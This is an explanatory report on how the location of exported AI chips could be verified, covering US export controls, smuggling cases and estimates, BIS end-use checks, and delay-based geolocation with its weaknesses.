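# Verifying the location of exported AI chips: what Lucid Computing, GeoComply and similar firms can offer export enforcement

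## Why do governments want to check where AI chips are?

Location verification is any method of checking where an AI chip is after export, from an inspector's visit to a remote measurement over the internet. Most of the interest in it comes from the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but has few ways to know where a chip goes after it is sold. GeoComply, Lucid Computing and a few similar firms offer or are building tools for remote checks. Some researchers also want the government to accredit private export auditors, who would do some of the checking and might use these tools.

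### The chips and the rules

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is necessary for training and running AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images. The leading designer is the American company Nvidia, whose A100, H100 and B200 models, listed from least to most powerful, appear repeatedly in the smuggling cases. Buyers seldom get a bare chip. A manufacturer mounts several, commonly eight, in an AI server, a computer that supplies them with memory, power and network connections. A data centre links many of these servers together.

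An export control is a legal restriction on sending certain goods to certain countries, users or uses. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs and enforces these controls, applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China. The rule aimed to hold back China's "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", as well as its intelligence gathering and surveillance (quoted in Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). Exporters need a licence to send China any chip above the performance thresholds. For years BIS presumed that it would refuse applications, but in January 2026 it began to consider them case by case for some chips below a new threshold (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

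The controls depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023, a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary has needed an export licence even if the subsidiary is outside China, for example in Malaysia. Exporters became unsure of this in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that included the same requirement. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, as Mondaq reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, took the guidance as proof that enforcement had lapsed in between. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) does not give the number of chips that Chinese subsidiaries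 bought in that year, but it cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia that would be consistent with such purchases.

BIS widened the controls again on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires an export licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies with headquarters in China. This applies even when a data centre takes on such customers long after the chips arrived, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A location check would not reveal this kind of breach, because the chip can still be in the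 building named in its paperwork.

"Licence" can also mean a technology licence, which is a paid right to use a firm's software or service and does not permit anyone to ship chips. An auditor might buy one from Lucid Computing, for example.

### From the designer to the end user

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place or user that its export authorisation does not cover. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave two reasons why AI chips are vulnerable to diversion. First, American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American officers have fewer chances to notice or stop a shipment. Second, the designer often does not sell directly to the end user. A chip may pass from the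 designer to a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and then the company that will run it, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert it.

The order itself may be false. In a March 2026 case, US authorities allege that three men forged end-user certifications, which state who will use the goods, and claimed that servers bound for China were for buyers in Thailand. Gerut reports that one of their orders was for 750 servers at $170 million. Another company's compliance controls stopped it, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. In another case, prosecutors told a court that a sham property company in Tampa, Florida, did get chips to China, sending 400 A100s through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Insiders at a server maker can also divert chips, as prosecutors allege of a co-founder of Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty.

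Chips can also disappear, or seem to disappear, after delivery. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the research organisation Epoch AI in *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the hardware in Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 is evidence that chips were not where Nvidia looked for them, but it does not show that they are in China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that inspections had left the impression that Megaspeed's people "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang also said that he had not believed the company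 was diverting chips, but he accepted that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Chinese government records also contain evidence of smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched these records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without credentials. In Southeast Asian trade data, Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. These amounts are small compared with the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported, but Kondi counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, and careful smugglers keep them out of the paperwork.

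### How many chips

Nobody has a count of the smuggled chips, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so one B200 counts for more than two. Smuggling supplied about a third of all the AI computing power in China on the central estimate, and most of it at the top of the range.

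Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. For the first, its researchers added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some shipments may not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected schemes. For the second, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors that journalists had found in China by a plausible sales volume for each, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the vendors make little effort to hide. The export-based estimate had a median of about 530,000, and the vendor-based estimate about 700,000. The researchers gave the export-based estimate more weight, but the combined median is still closer to the higher number because averaging two lopsided distributions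 pushes the median up.

The export-side estimate is less solid than its list of a dozen cases suggests, because two allegations, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court has yet found either true. The estimate depends even more on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light, with a middle value of 25%, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Several cases also appear on both sides, so the two estimates are not quite independent and their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

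Tavenner, writing for CSET, cites a smaller estimate, that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't say whose it is. Two published estimates, in different units, would fit. One is from Epoch AI, and the other is from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who projected forward an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

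| Estimate | Years | Unit | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Physical chips | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | Physical chips | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

If CSET's figure is Epoch AI's chip count, then "over 450,000" and "660,000" are the same estimate in different units and don't conflict. The estimates also share much of their method, because Epoch AI modelled its Chinese side on the CNAS work. They support only an order of magnitude, probably hundreds of thousands of chips over two years.

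### What BIS can check

BIS reviews export licence applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, keeps lists of foreign parties that exporters must avoid or treat with caution, and investigates violations. It also carries out end-use checks, some of them before it grants a licence, to establish that the buyer is genuine. In others, called post-shipment verifications, an export control officer visits the buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are there and being used properly.

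BIS does not do many checks. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the audit agency of Congress, counts 1,509 in 2023, up from 1,033 ten years before. The count covers both kinds of check, all countries and all the goods that BIS controls, from machine parts to firearms. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, thinks that very few of the checks concern AI chips, and adds that a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer's territory includes four of the five countries that BIS singled out for their diversion risk in November 2026.

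The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined how BIS handled the checks in China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for post-shipment verification, or about one in 14,600. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and the other 76 had passed the deadlines for closing a case, half of them by more than a year. Because of these delays, BIS had left the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory cases off its watch list. The system cannot alert supervisors to overdue checks, and BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted both recommendations.

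The audit covers goods of every kind, so it does not show how often chips were checked. It also covers only goods that exporters openly sent to China. A server that a smuggler buys for a data centre in Malaysia is recorded as an export to Malaysia, so even a flawless programme of visits in China would not cover it.

BIS may get more staff. It has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, compared with $235 million the year before, and the plan includes 40 more export control officers abroad, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. Keeping staff is also difficult. Transport Topics reported turnover of nearly 20% in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These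 devices help when officials already suspect a shipment, but they are less useful for chips in an ordinary data centre, which stay in use for years and which the owner could move at any time. This has led to interest in remote checks that officials could repeat often, and to a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require location verification.

### Knowing which chip is answering

An officer in a data centre can read the serial number on a server, but a remote checker has only a message from a machine that somebody else controls. Later sections use a few ideas for making such a message trustworthy.

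The simplest measure is a chip registry, a record of who owns each chip and where it should be. Without one, officials who find that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur can't tell whether it is supposed to be there. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a central registry alongside remote checks.

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and vouches for a matching public key. The checker sends the chip a new random number. The chip uses its secret key to sign that number together with a digital fingerprint of its software, and the checker tests the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, an old answer won't pass the check. The proof is reliable only if the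 key stays secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract it. Another machine could then use the key to impersonate the chip.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter unnoticed. On an ordinary server, the operator can inspect and change any program, including one that reports on the operator. If the program that answers location checks runs inside the protected part, an outsider can use attestation to confirm that it is the right program, and the operator cannot secretly change it while it runs.

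## How can signal delay show where a chip is?

Attestation lets a checker establish which chip is answering, but not where it is. GPS and internet-address lookup work badly for locating chips in data centres. Most proposals for AI chips instead use delay-based location verification, in which trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers or landmarks, send the chip a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. The method is also called ping-based or latency-based verification. A ping is a short message that one machine sends another to see how fast it answers.

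### GPS and internet addresses

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals. These often can't get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), so the owner would probably have to install an antenna outside. Civilian GPS signals are also easy to fake because they aren't encrypted. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne's 2024 paper for IAPS cites an attack that cost about $200, and another in which a University of Texas team used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

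Address lookup, which uses a database to match a machine's numerical internet address to a place, has a different weakness. An operator can route traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) or another intermediary, and the lookup will then return the intermediary's location. An operator could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur by renting a server there. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired proposal to the internet's main standards body, the IETF, gives this as a reason for replacing such lookups.

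Timing is much less precise than GPS, which is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres in most cases. Brass and Aarne expect delay measurements to be accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. But an export officer mostly needs to know which country a chip is in. The operator of a data centre can fake a satellite signal or rent an address, but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

### Timing a reply

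A single check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends a new random number, called a challenge, to the machine that contains the chip, and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The signed reply travels back to the landmark, which records the time again and tests the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time, the interval between sending and receiving, into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

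The random number makes old answers useless, as in ordinary attestation, and also prevents the operator from sending an answer early. If the number were predictable, the chip could reply before the question arrived and seem closer than it is.

Brass and Aarne point out that the landmark can do all the timekeeping, so only its clock has to be accurate. In some versions of the method the chip timestamps its messages, but the checker must then trust a clock in somebody else's building.

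The server's central processing unit (CPU), its general-purpose processor, normally handles internet traffic, not the AI chip. A later IAPS outline for building such a system therefore has the CPU relay messages, while the signing key stays inside the AI chip. The owner also has to adjust the firewall, because most data centres block pings from unknown senders.

Network traffic can delay any single message, so the IAPS outline suggests that the landmark take about 20 measurements in a row and keep only the shortest. Congestion can lengthen a reply time but never shorten it, so the shortest time is the closest to the physical minimum, while an average would include the delays from congestion. The outline also recommends repeating the check over hours or days before anyone treats a slow chip as suspicious.

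### From milliseconds to kilometres

The conversion is a short formula:

d ≤ c × (T − p) / 2

Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, c is the speed of the signal, T is the round-trip time, and p is the time the chip spends on signing. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. It holds even when the outward and return routes differ, since neither can be shorter than a straight line.

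Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km.

Suppose a company has registered a chip at a data centre near Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply in 10 milliseconds. Ignoring processing time, the chip is at most 1,500 km away if the signal travelled at the speed of light, or 1,000 km if it went through fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back at the speed of light, or 26 in fibre, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen. Even Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 km away, and a round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light. The reply therefore rules out all of China except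 a few outposts on reefs in the South China Sea.

The test doesn't confirm that the chip is in Singapore. A chip in Jakarta, Ho Chi Minh City or Bangkok could also pass, because all three cities are within 1,500 km of Singapore.

A slower reply rules out fewer places. If the reply had taken 30 milliseconds, the limit would be 4,500 km, or 3,000 km in fibre, and Shenzhen would be within it. That wouldn't be evidence that the chip is in Shenzhen, because a chip just across the strait in Malaysia could reply as slowly if it had a slow connection or its operator added delay on purpose.

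Replies are usually slower than they could be. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by GeoComply and the American Security Fund (ASF), a non-profit that campaigns for the bill of that name, explains that cables go around mountains and undersea obstacles, networks become congested, and messages pass through more equipment inside the data centre. Internet companies also choose routes for commercial reasons. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. They also found that messages took about 350 milliseconds both between Seoul and Shanghai and between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far.

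### Which speed to use

How much a result can show depends on the value chosen for c. Brass and Aarne illustrate their design with a landmark in Osaka and real timing data. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts it within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. If the same chip were in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 km, so the checker couldn't rule out China and should investigate.

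The Tokyo result depends on the assumption that the signal went through fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal can travel 1,400 km in 4.665 milliseconds, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. A smuggler with an exceptionally fast radio or laser link could therefore, in theory, produce the same delay from Shanghai. Nobody is likely to build such a link for a handful of chips, and a second landmark in Tokyo would settle whether the chip was there.

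Using the speed of light in a vacuum everywhere would remove that assumption. But after some experiments with real timing data, Brass and Aarne concluded that chips in permitted places would then often fail to reply fast enough, perhaps more than half the time. The landmarks would have to be closer to the chips.

The IAPS outline instead recommends calibration. The landmarks ping one another across known distances, and the checker fits a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay and holds for about 95% of the measurements. Because ordinary traffic is slower than the fibre limit, the curve gives much smaller distances than the formula does. But the curve describes how networks usually behave, so in about 5% of measurements the true distance exceeds its maximum even when nobody is cheating. An operator with an unusually good private cable could also make a chip appear closer than it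 is. ASF and GeoComply's claim that nobody can do this is strictly true only of a system that uses the speed of light in a vacuum.

### Close to a border

Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, than for one in Singapore, which is much farther away. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, or within 1.4 milliseconds if it travelled through fibre.

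| From | To | Distance | Shortest round trip at light speed | Shortest round trip in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17.3 ms | 26 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 13.3 ms | 20 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 9.1 ms | 13.6 ms |
| Hanoi | Chinese border | 140 km | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |

*AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how close a landmark must be to the chip. The distance to the border sets the longest acceptable reply time, and the speed of the local network determines how far a message can go in that time. The post assumes a network that takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times as long as a straight fibre would. With a limit of 6 milliseconds, which suits a border 900 km away, the landmark must be within 100 km of the chip. The same calculation for Hanoi gives about 15 km, so the landmark would have to be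 in the city.

Moving the landmark south, away from China, wouldn't help. Each extra kilometre from the border would add less than 0.01 milliseconds to the time limit, but each extra kilometre from the chip would add 0.06 milliseconds to the reply time.

Replies this fast do occur. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) located a rented B200, and the nearest measuring device recorded a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds. In that time a signal can reach a server at most 79 km away through fibre, or 119 km away at the speed of light, and return. Even with the larger distance, a measuring device in Hanoi that got the same result could rule out China, though only by about 20 km. However, the signal went to an open network port on the server, and the GPU didn't have to sign anything.

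For data centres near a border, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding satellite positioning. Some newer services, such as the authenticated signal from Europe's Galileo system, are harder to fake than GPS, but the owner would still have to install an antenna.

Another option is to put the landmark inside the data centre. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, described this in a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted electronic module would challenge the GPUs around it, and a signed reply within 10 microseconds would prove that a GPU was close by. The formula gives a limit of 1.5 km. The checker would need to know that nobody had moved the module, and the GPU would have to sign its reply within those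 10 microseconds.

### How long does the chip take to sign?

Each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time adds 150 km of uncertainty to the distance. Suppose the reply from Singapore takes 10 milliseconds and the chip needs between 2 and 6 milliseconds to sign. The signal then travelled for between 4 and 8 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 1,200 km away. The checker can safely subtract only 2 milliseconds, the shortest possible signing time. Subtracting the average of 4 would give a limit of 900 km, and a chip that signed quickly could be 300 km beyond it.

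If a checker doesn't know the signing time, it is always safe to subtract nothing from the measured delay. Near Singapore the check would still work, since a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China and Hainan without any subtraction. In Hanoi the same 4-millisecond uncertainty would make the check worthless, because the entire allowance is less than 1 millisecond.

Good measurements of signing time are hard to find. The *Confidential Compute Attestation Guide* from the cloud provider io.net gives a time of 45 to 60 seconds for the first run of Nvidia's attestation routine. Most of that time has little to do with signing, because the routine also downloads reference files from Nvidia. A landmark that timed the whole routine, even at 45 seconds, could only place the chip within nearly seven million kilometres. The formula requires the time to sign one random number, and there seems to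 be no public figure for an H100 or B200. Until Nvidia or somebody else measures that time and how much it varies, nobody can say how small a distance a signed reply can establish.

The problem is worse if the chip has to do more than sign. Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by a key, which an attacker might extract. The GPU runs a program whose result depends on those differences, and the landmark times the answer. Each run took about 2.9 seconds on an H200. If an operator could make the GPU finish 0.6% sooner, perhaps by raising its clock speed, the operator would gain 17 milliseconds, enough for a signal to go from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge this danger, but they tested how well the program distinguishes GPUs, not whether someone could speed it up.

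A designer can also take the signature out of the timed interval. In the IAPS outline, the chip proves its identity when the connection opens, and the landmark then times a series of pings. Signing time no longer affects the measurement, but the CPU might be answering the pings instead of the AI chip. The checker would then know only where the CPU is, and would need some other assurance that the AI chip is in the same machine. According to the outline, this assurance is easier to get with newer products that combine the two processors.

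In 1993, the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum described a protocol called distance bounding, which was meant to stop a fraudster from relaying messages between a checkpoint and a genuine device somewhere else. The checkpoint sends single random bits, and the device answers each one immediately. Nobody else can supply the answers, because they depend on secret bits that the device has already committed to. The device signs a record of the exchange only after it ends, so the slow signature doesn't affect the timing. An AI chip could do something similar if its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, could answer single bits quickly and at a steady speed.

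### Several landmarks, or one close one

A single landmark shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle. A second landmark adds another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. Each further landmark can make that area smaller.

Alpay and Alpay show how much the choice of landmarks matters. For a machine in Sofia, they got usable times from 30 of 48 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. They then checked 11 false locations against the circles and ruled out nine, including New York and Mumbai, but Reykjavik fit the measurements as well as Sofia did.

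The B200 test used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, and received replies from 169 of them. The overlap placed the machine within 44 km of its stated address and ruled out all 11 false locations. A V100, an older Nvidia GPU, was further from the nearest reliable device, and the method placed it only within 270 km using 167 devices. Both tests treated the provider's stated address as correct, so they show only that the timing agreed with that address. The timing would have agreed just as well with a false address in the next town.

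One of the 169 devices reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered location, so the device presumably wasn't there. Including its tiny circle would have ruled out the target machine's real location, so the researchers used a method that looks for the largest set of circles that all overlap. ASF and GeoComply propose that landmarks also ping one another regularly, to catch such errors before anyone accuses a chip owner.

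Export enforcement often needs only a rough location. To establish that a chip is outside China, an officer needs a circle that contains the chip and doesn't reach China. One landmark is enough if it is close to the chip and the chip answers quickly. Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that if a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a nearby landmark can rule out that it is much further away.

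Brass and Aarne estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide to rule out restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need several each, while places near China or Russia would need about one for every major city. Finding a chip anywhere in the world without knowing where to start takes more. AI Frontiers estimates that good worldwide accuracy would require fewer than 500. Because measuring many machines from distant landmarks is slow, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024) have tested ways to choose a smaller set from a large pool. A checker with a chip registry could start with the landmark closest to the chip's registered location.

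### From lost data to smuggled chips

Internet researchers used delay to locate machines long before anyone wanted to locate AI chips. In 2004, Bamba Gueye and colleagues published the method of converting delays into maximum distances and finding where the resulting circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues review later methods. Some researchers replaced the fixed speed with curves fitted to real traffic. Others replaced the circles' sharp boundaries with a probability for each location, calculated from each landmark's past measurements.

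Cloud computing then created a reason to check up on the operator of a machine. A contract or law might require a customer's data to stay in one country, while the provider could save money by moving it to another. In 2013, Gondree and Peterson proposed a scheme for verifying that data was where the provider had promised. They assumed that the sites had no private connection much better than the public internet, and acknowledged that a provider who rented unused fibre could undermine the scheme. That assumption may have been reasonable for a company trying to cut costs, but it is less reasonable for a smuggler backed by a government.

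Brass and Aarne applied this work to export controls in April 2024. Their main contribution was to narrow the question to whether a chip is outside a restricted country, which is much easier to show than its exact location. They didn't claim to have solved the harder problem of locating an unknown chip anywhere on earth against a determined opponent. They call a place covered if the nearest restricted territory is farther away than the distance limit that timing can establish there. If the reply is too slow, nobody can rule out a restricted location, and an investigator takes over.

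Their design uses ordinary equipment. Each chip needs a unique key in protected storage and a small program to answer challenges, and the landmarks can be standard servers in data centres with fast connections. They thought the security modules already in Nvidia's and AMD's chips could probably hold the key and answer the challenges after a firmware update.

### What people have built

A small team of data centre security specialists tested the idea on an H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks from publicly available software. According to Transformer, the landmarks were servers on Google's cloud service. The prototype therefore showed that an existing chip can take part without new hardware and that a checker can rent landmarks instead of building them. However, the people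 demonstrating it wanted it to work, and the chip's operator was cooperating. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype rudimentary.

Nvidia has since developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the signal delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported in December 2025.

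The accuracy figures that supporters quote come mostly from general research on internet geolocation. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median error of about 60 miles (100 km). The IAPS outline gives a similar figure, based on one test in Europe with 80 landmarks and one in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense networks. Most of the countries that worry BIS are in Southeast Asia, and the outline warns that where infrastructure is less developed, providers may route domestic traffic through other countries, which would lengthen the delays. It says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

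Trade associations have objected more broadly that nobody has validated the technology on a global scale. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, calls the demand for global validation a Catch-22, because it would require deploying the technology first. Although a full test does require deployment, a partial test with a few landmarks in Johor, Bangkok and Hanoi, and some chips in known places, would be enough to find out how often chips reply in time when they are where their owners say they are.

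Experts disagree more about when the method could be ready than about whether it can work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high within two to four years, and its precision as relatively low. Avellar and Grunewald say it could be ready in about a year and rate its effectiveness as high. They point out that a chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection. A landmark can't reach a chip in a crate or a warehouse, so a server that smugglers divert before installation won't reply.

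## How far can a location result be trusted?

A quick, correctly signed reply proves that a particular key is near a particular landmark server. It proves that the chip is in the right country only if the key is still inside the chip, the server has reported the true response time, and the checker's distance limit allows for the fastest connection the operator could have. The chip must also be switched on and connected to be checked at all.

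These assumptions are safer with some chip owners than with others. Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper for IAPS considers a range of owners. An American technology company gains little from cheating and has a reputation to lose. A shell company with ties to a hostile government will spend more on cheating but still wants to avoid discovery. An intelligence agency can spend heavily and may not care about being discovered. Brass and Aarne think that even imperfect checks would deter the technology company and probably the shell company. They expect the same checks to only raise the agency's smuggling costs and catch an occasional mistake. They compare the checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though a skilled attacker can get past it.

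### Is the key still inside the chip?

Extracting a chip's private key would take highly specialised tools, but it isn't impossible, so ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* goes too far in calling the key "unextractable". The key belongs to a set of Nvidia security features called Confidential Compute. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, point out that Nvidia didn't design these features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove.

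A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could use another machine to pass the location check, wherever the chip was. But each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. The danger is therefore probably greater for a few valuable chips than for a shipment of thousands.

The main defence is tamper-resistant hardware, which O'Gara and colleagues list among the open problems because it may have to withstand attacks by states. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an inspector who has read a chip's serial number could also verify the chip's identity cryptographically while it is running. This check would fail if the chip had been moved and only its key remained in the building.

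### Identifying a chip without a key

Tee and Happel's method, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, identifies a GPU by its manufacturing differences instead of a stored key.

A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel. The fingerprinting program makes them race, over many rounds, to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach it varies between GPUs, and the program records this order as a fingerprint. The checker supplies a number, called a seed, that sets random delays in the race and so changes the fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. As with an ordinary challenge, the checker would use each seed only once.

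Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and used the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In another test, with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, the fingerprints clearly differed from seed to seed.

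This is a good result for a first attempt, but the task was easier than the one a checker would face. The program had to choose the closest match among 24 known GPUs. A checker would need to know whether the GPU that responded was the registered one or an unknown one, and the accuracy figures don't cover unknown GPUs. A checker would also have far more chips to test. If the accuracy were 98.5% across a million chips, each round of checks would misidentify 15,000. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more fingerprints per chip.

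Recording enough fingerprints for weekly checks over five years would also take the manufacturer about 100 minutes per chip before sale. The checks would use up 260 seeds, and each seed would take eight runs of 2.9 seconds.

Nobody yet knows whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, travels, heats up or restarts. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that an attacker would need the GPU to work out the right answer. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones would still face new ones. For now, a stored key is the more practical way to identify a chip, and fingerprints are a possible backup.

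### Are the landmarks honest?

Anyone who takes control of a landmark can make it report false times. A time that is too short could let a chip in China pass the check, and one that is too long could make an honest owner look suspicious. In a 2021 experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, false times from a third of the landmarks moved a machine's estimated location by about 700 km.

Brass and Aarne recommend locking the landmark servers in cages and removing all unnecessary software from them. Landmarks inside China would give more precise measurements, but the Chinese military could get physical access to them. The later IAPS outline adds that landmarks can use attestation to prove that nobody has altered their software. It also recommends a way of combining measurements that stays accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are faulty or compromised.

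That last defence requires several landmarks, even though one nearby landmark can be enough to rule out China. With only one, the whole result depends on that server not being compromised, so a checker that wants this protection has to pay for more landmarks than the geometry requires.

Scott Best of the chip company Rambus describes a related problem in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A chip that calculates its own position could be connected to impostor servers inside a private data centre. Authenticated connections, in which the landmark also has to prove its identity, solve this. The problem is less serious when the landmark does the timing, because an impostor can send the chip false information but can't put a false result in the real landmark's records. It would matter more if the chip were designed to shut down or keep running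 based on its own location estimate.

### Can a chip seem closer than it is?

ASF and GeoComply's claim that nobody can make a chip seem closer than it is holds only if the distance limit is calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum. If the calculation assumes a slower speed, an operator with an unusually fast connection could make a chip seem somewhat closer than it is, and an example from South Korea shows by how much.

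Microsoft's cloud data centres in Seoul and Busan are about 325 km apart, and the median round-trip time between them was 10 milliseconds in the month to 19 June 2024. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km, whatever its connection, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

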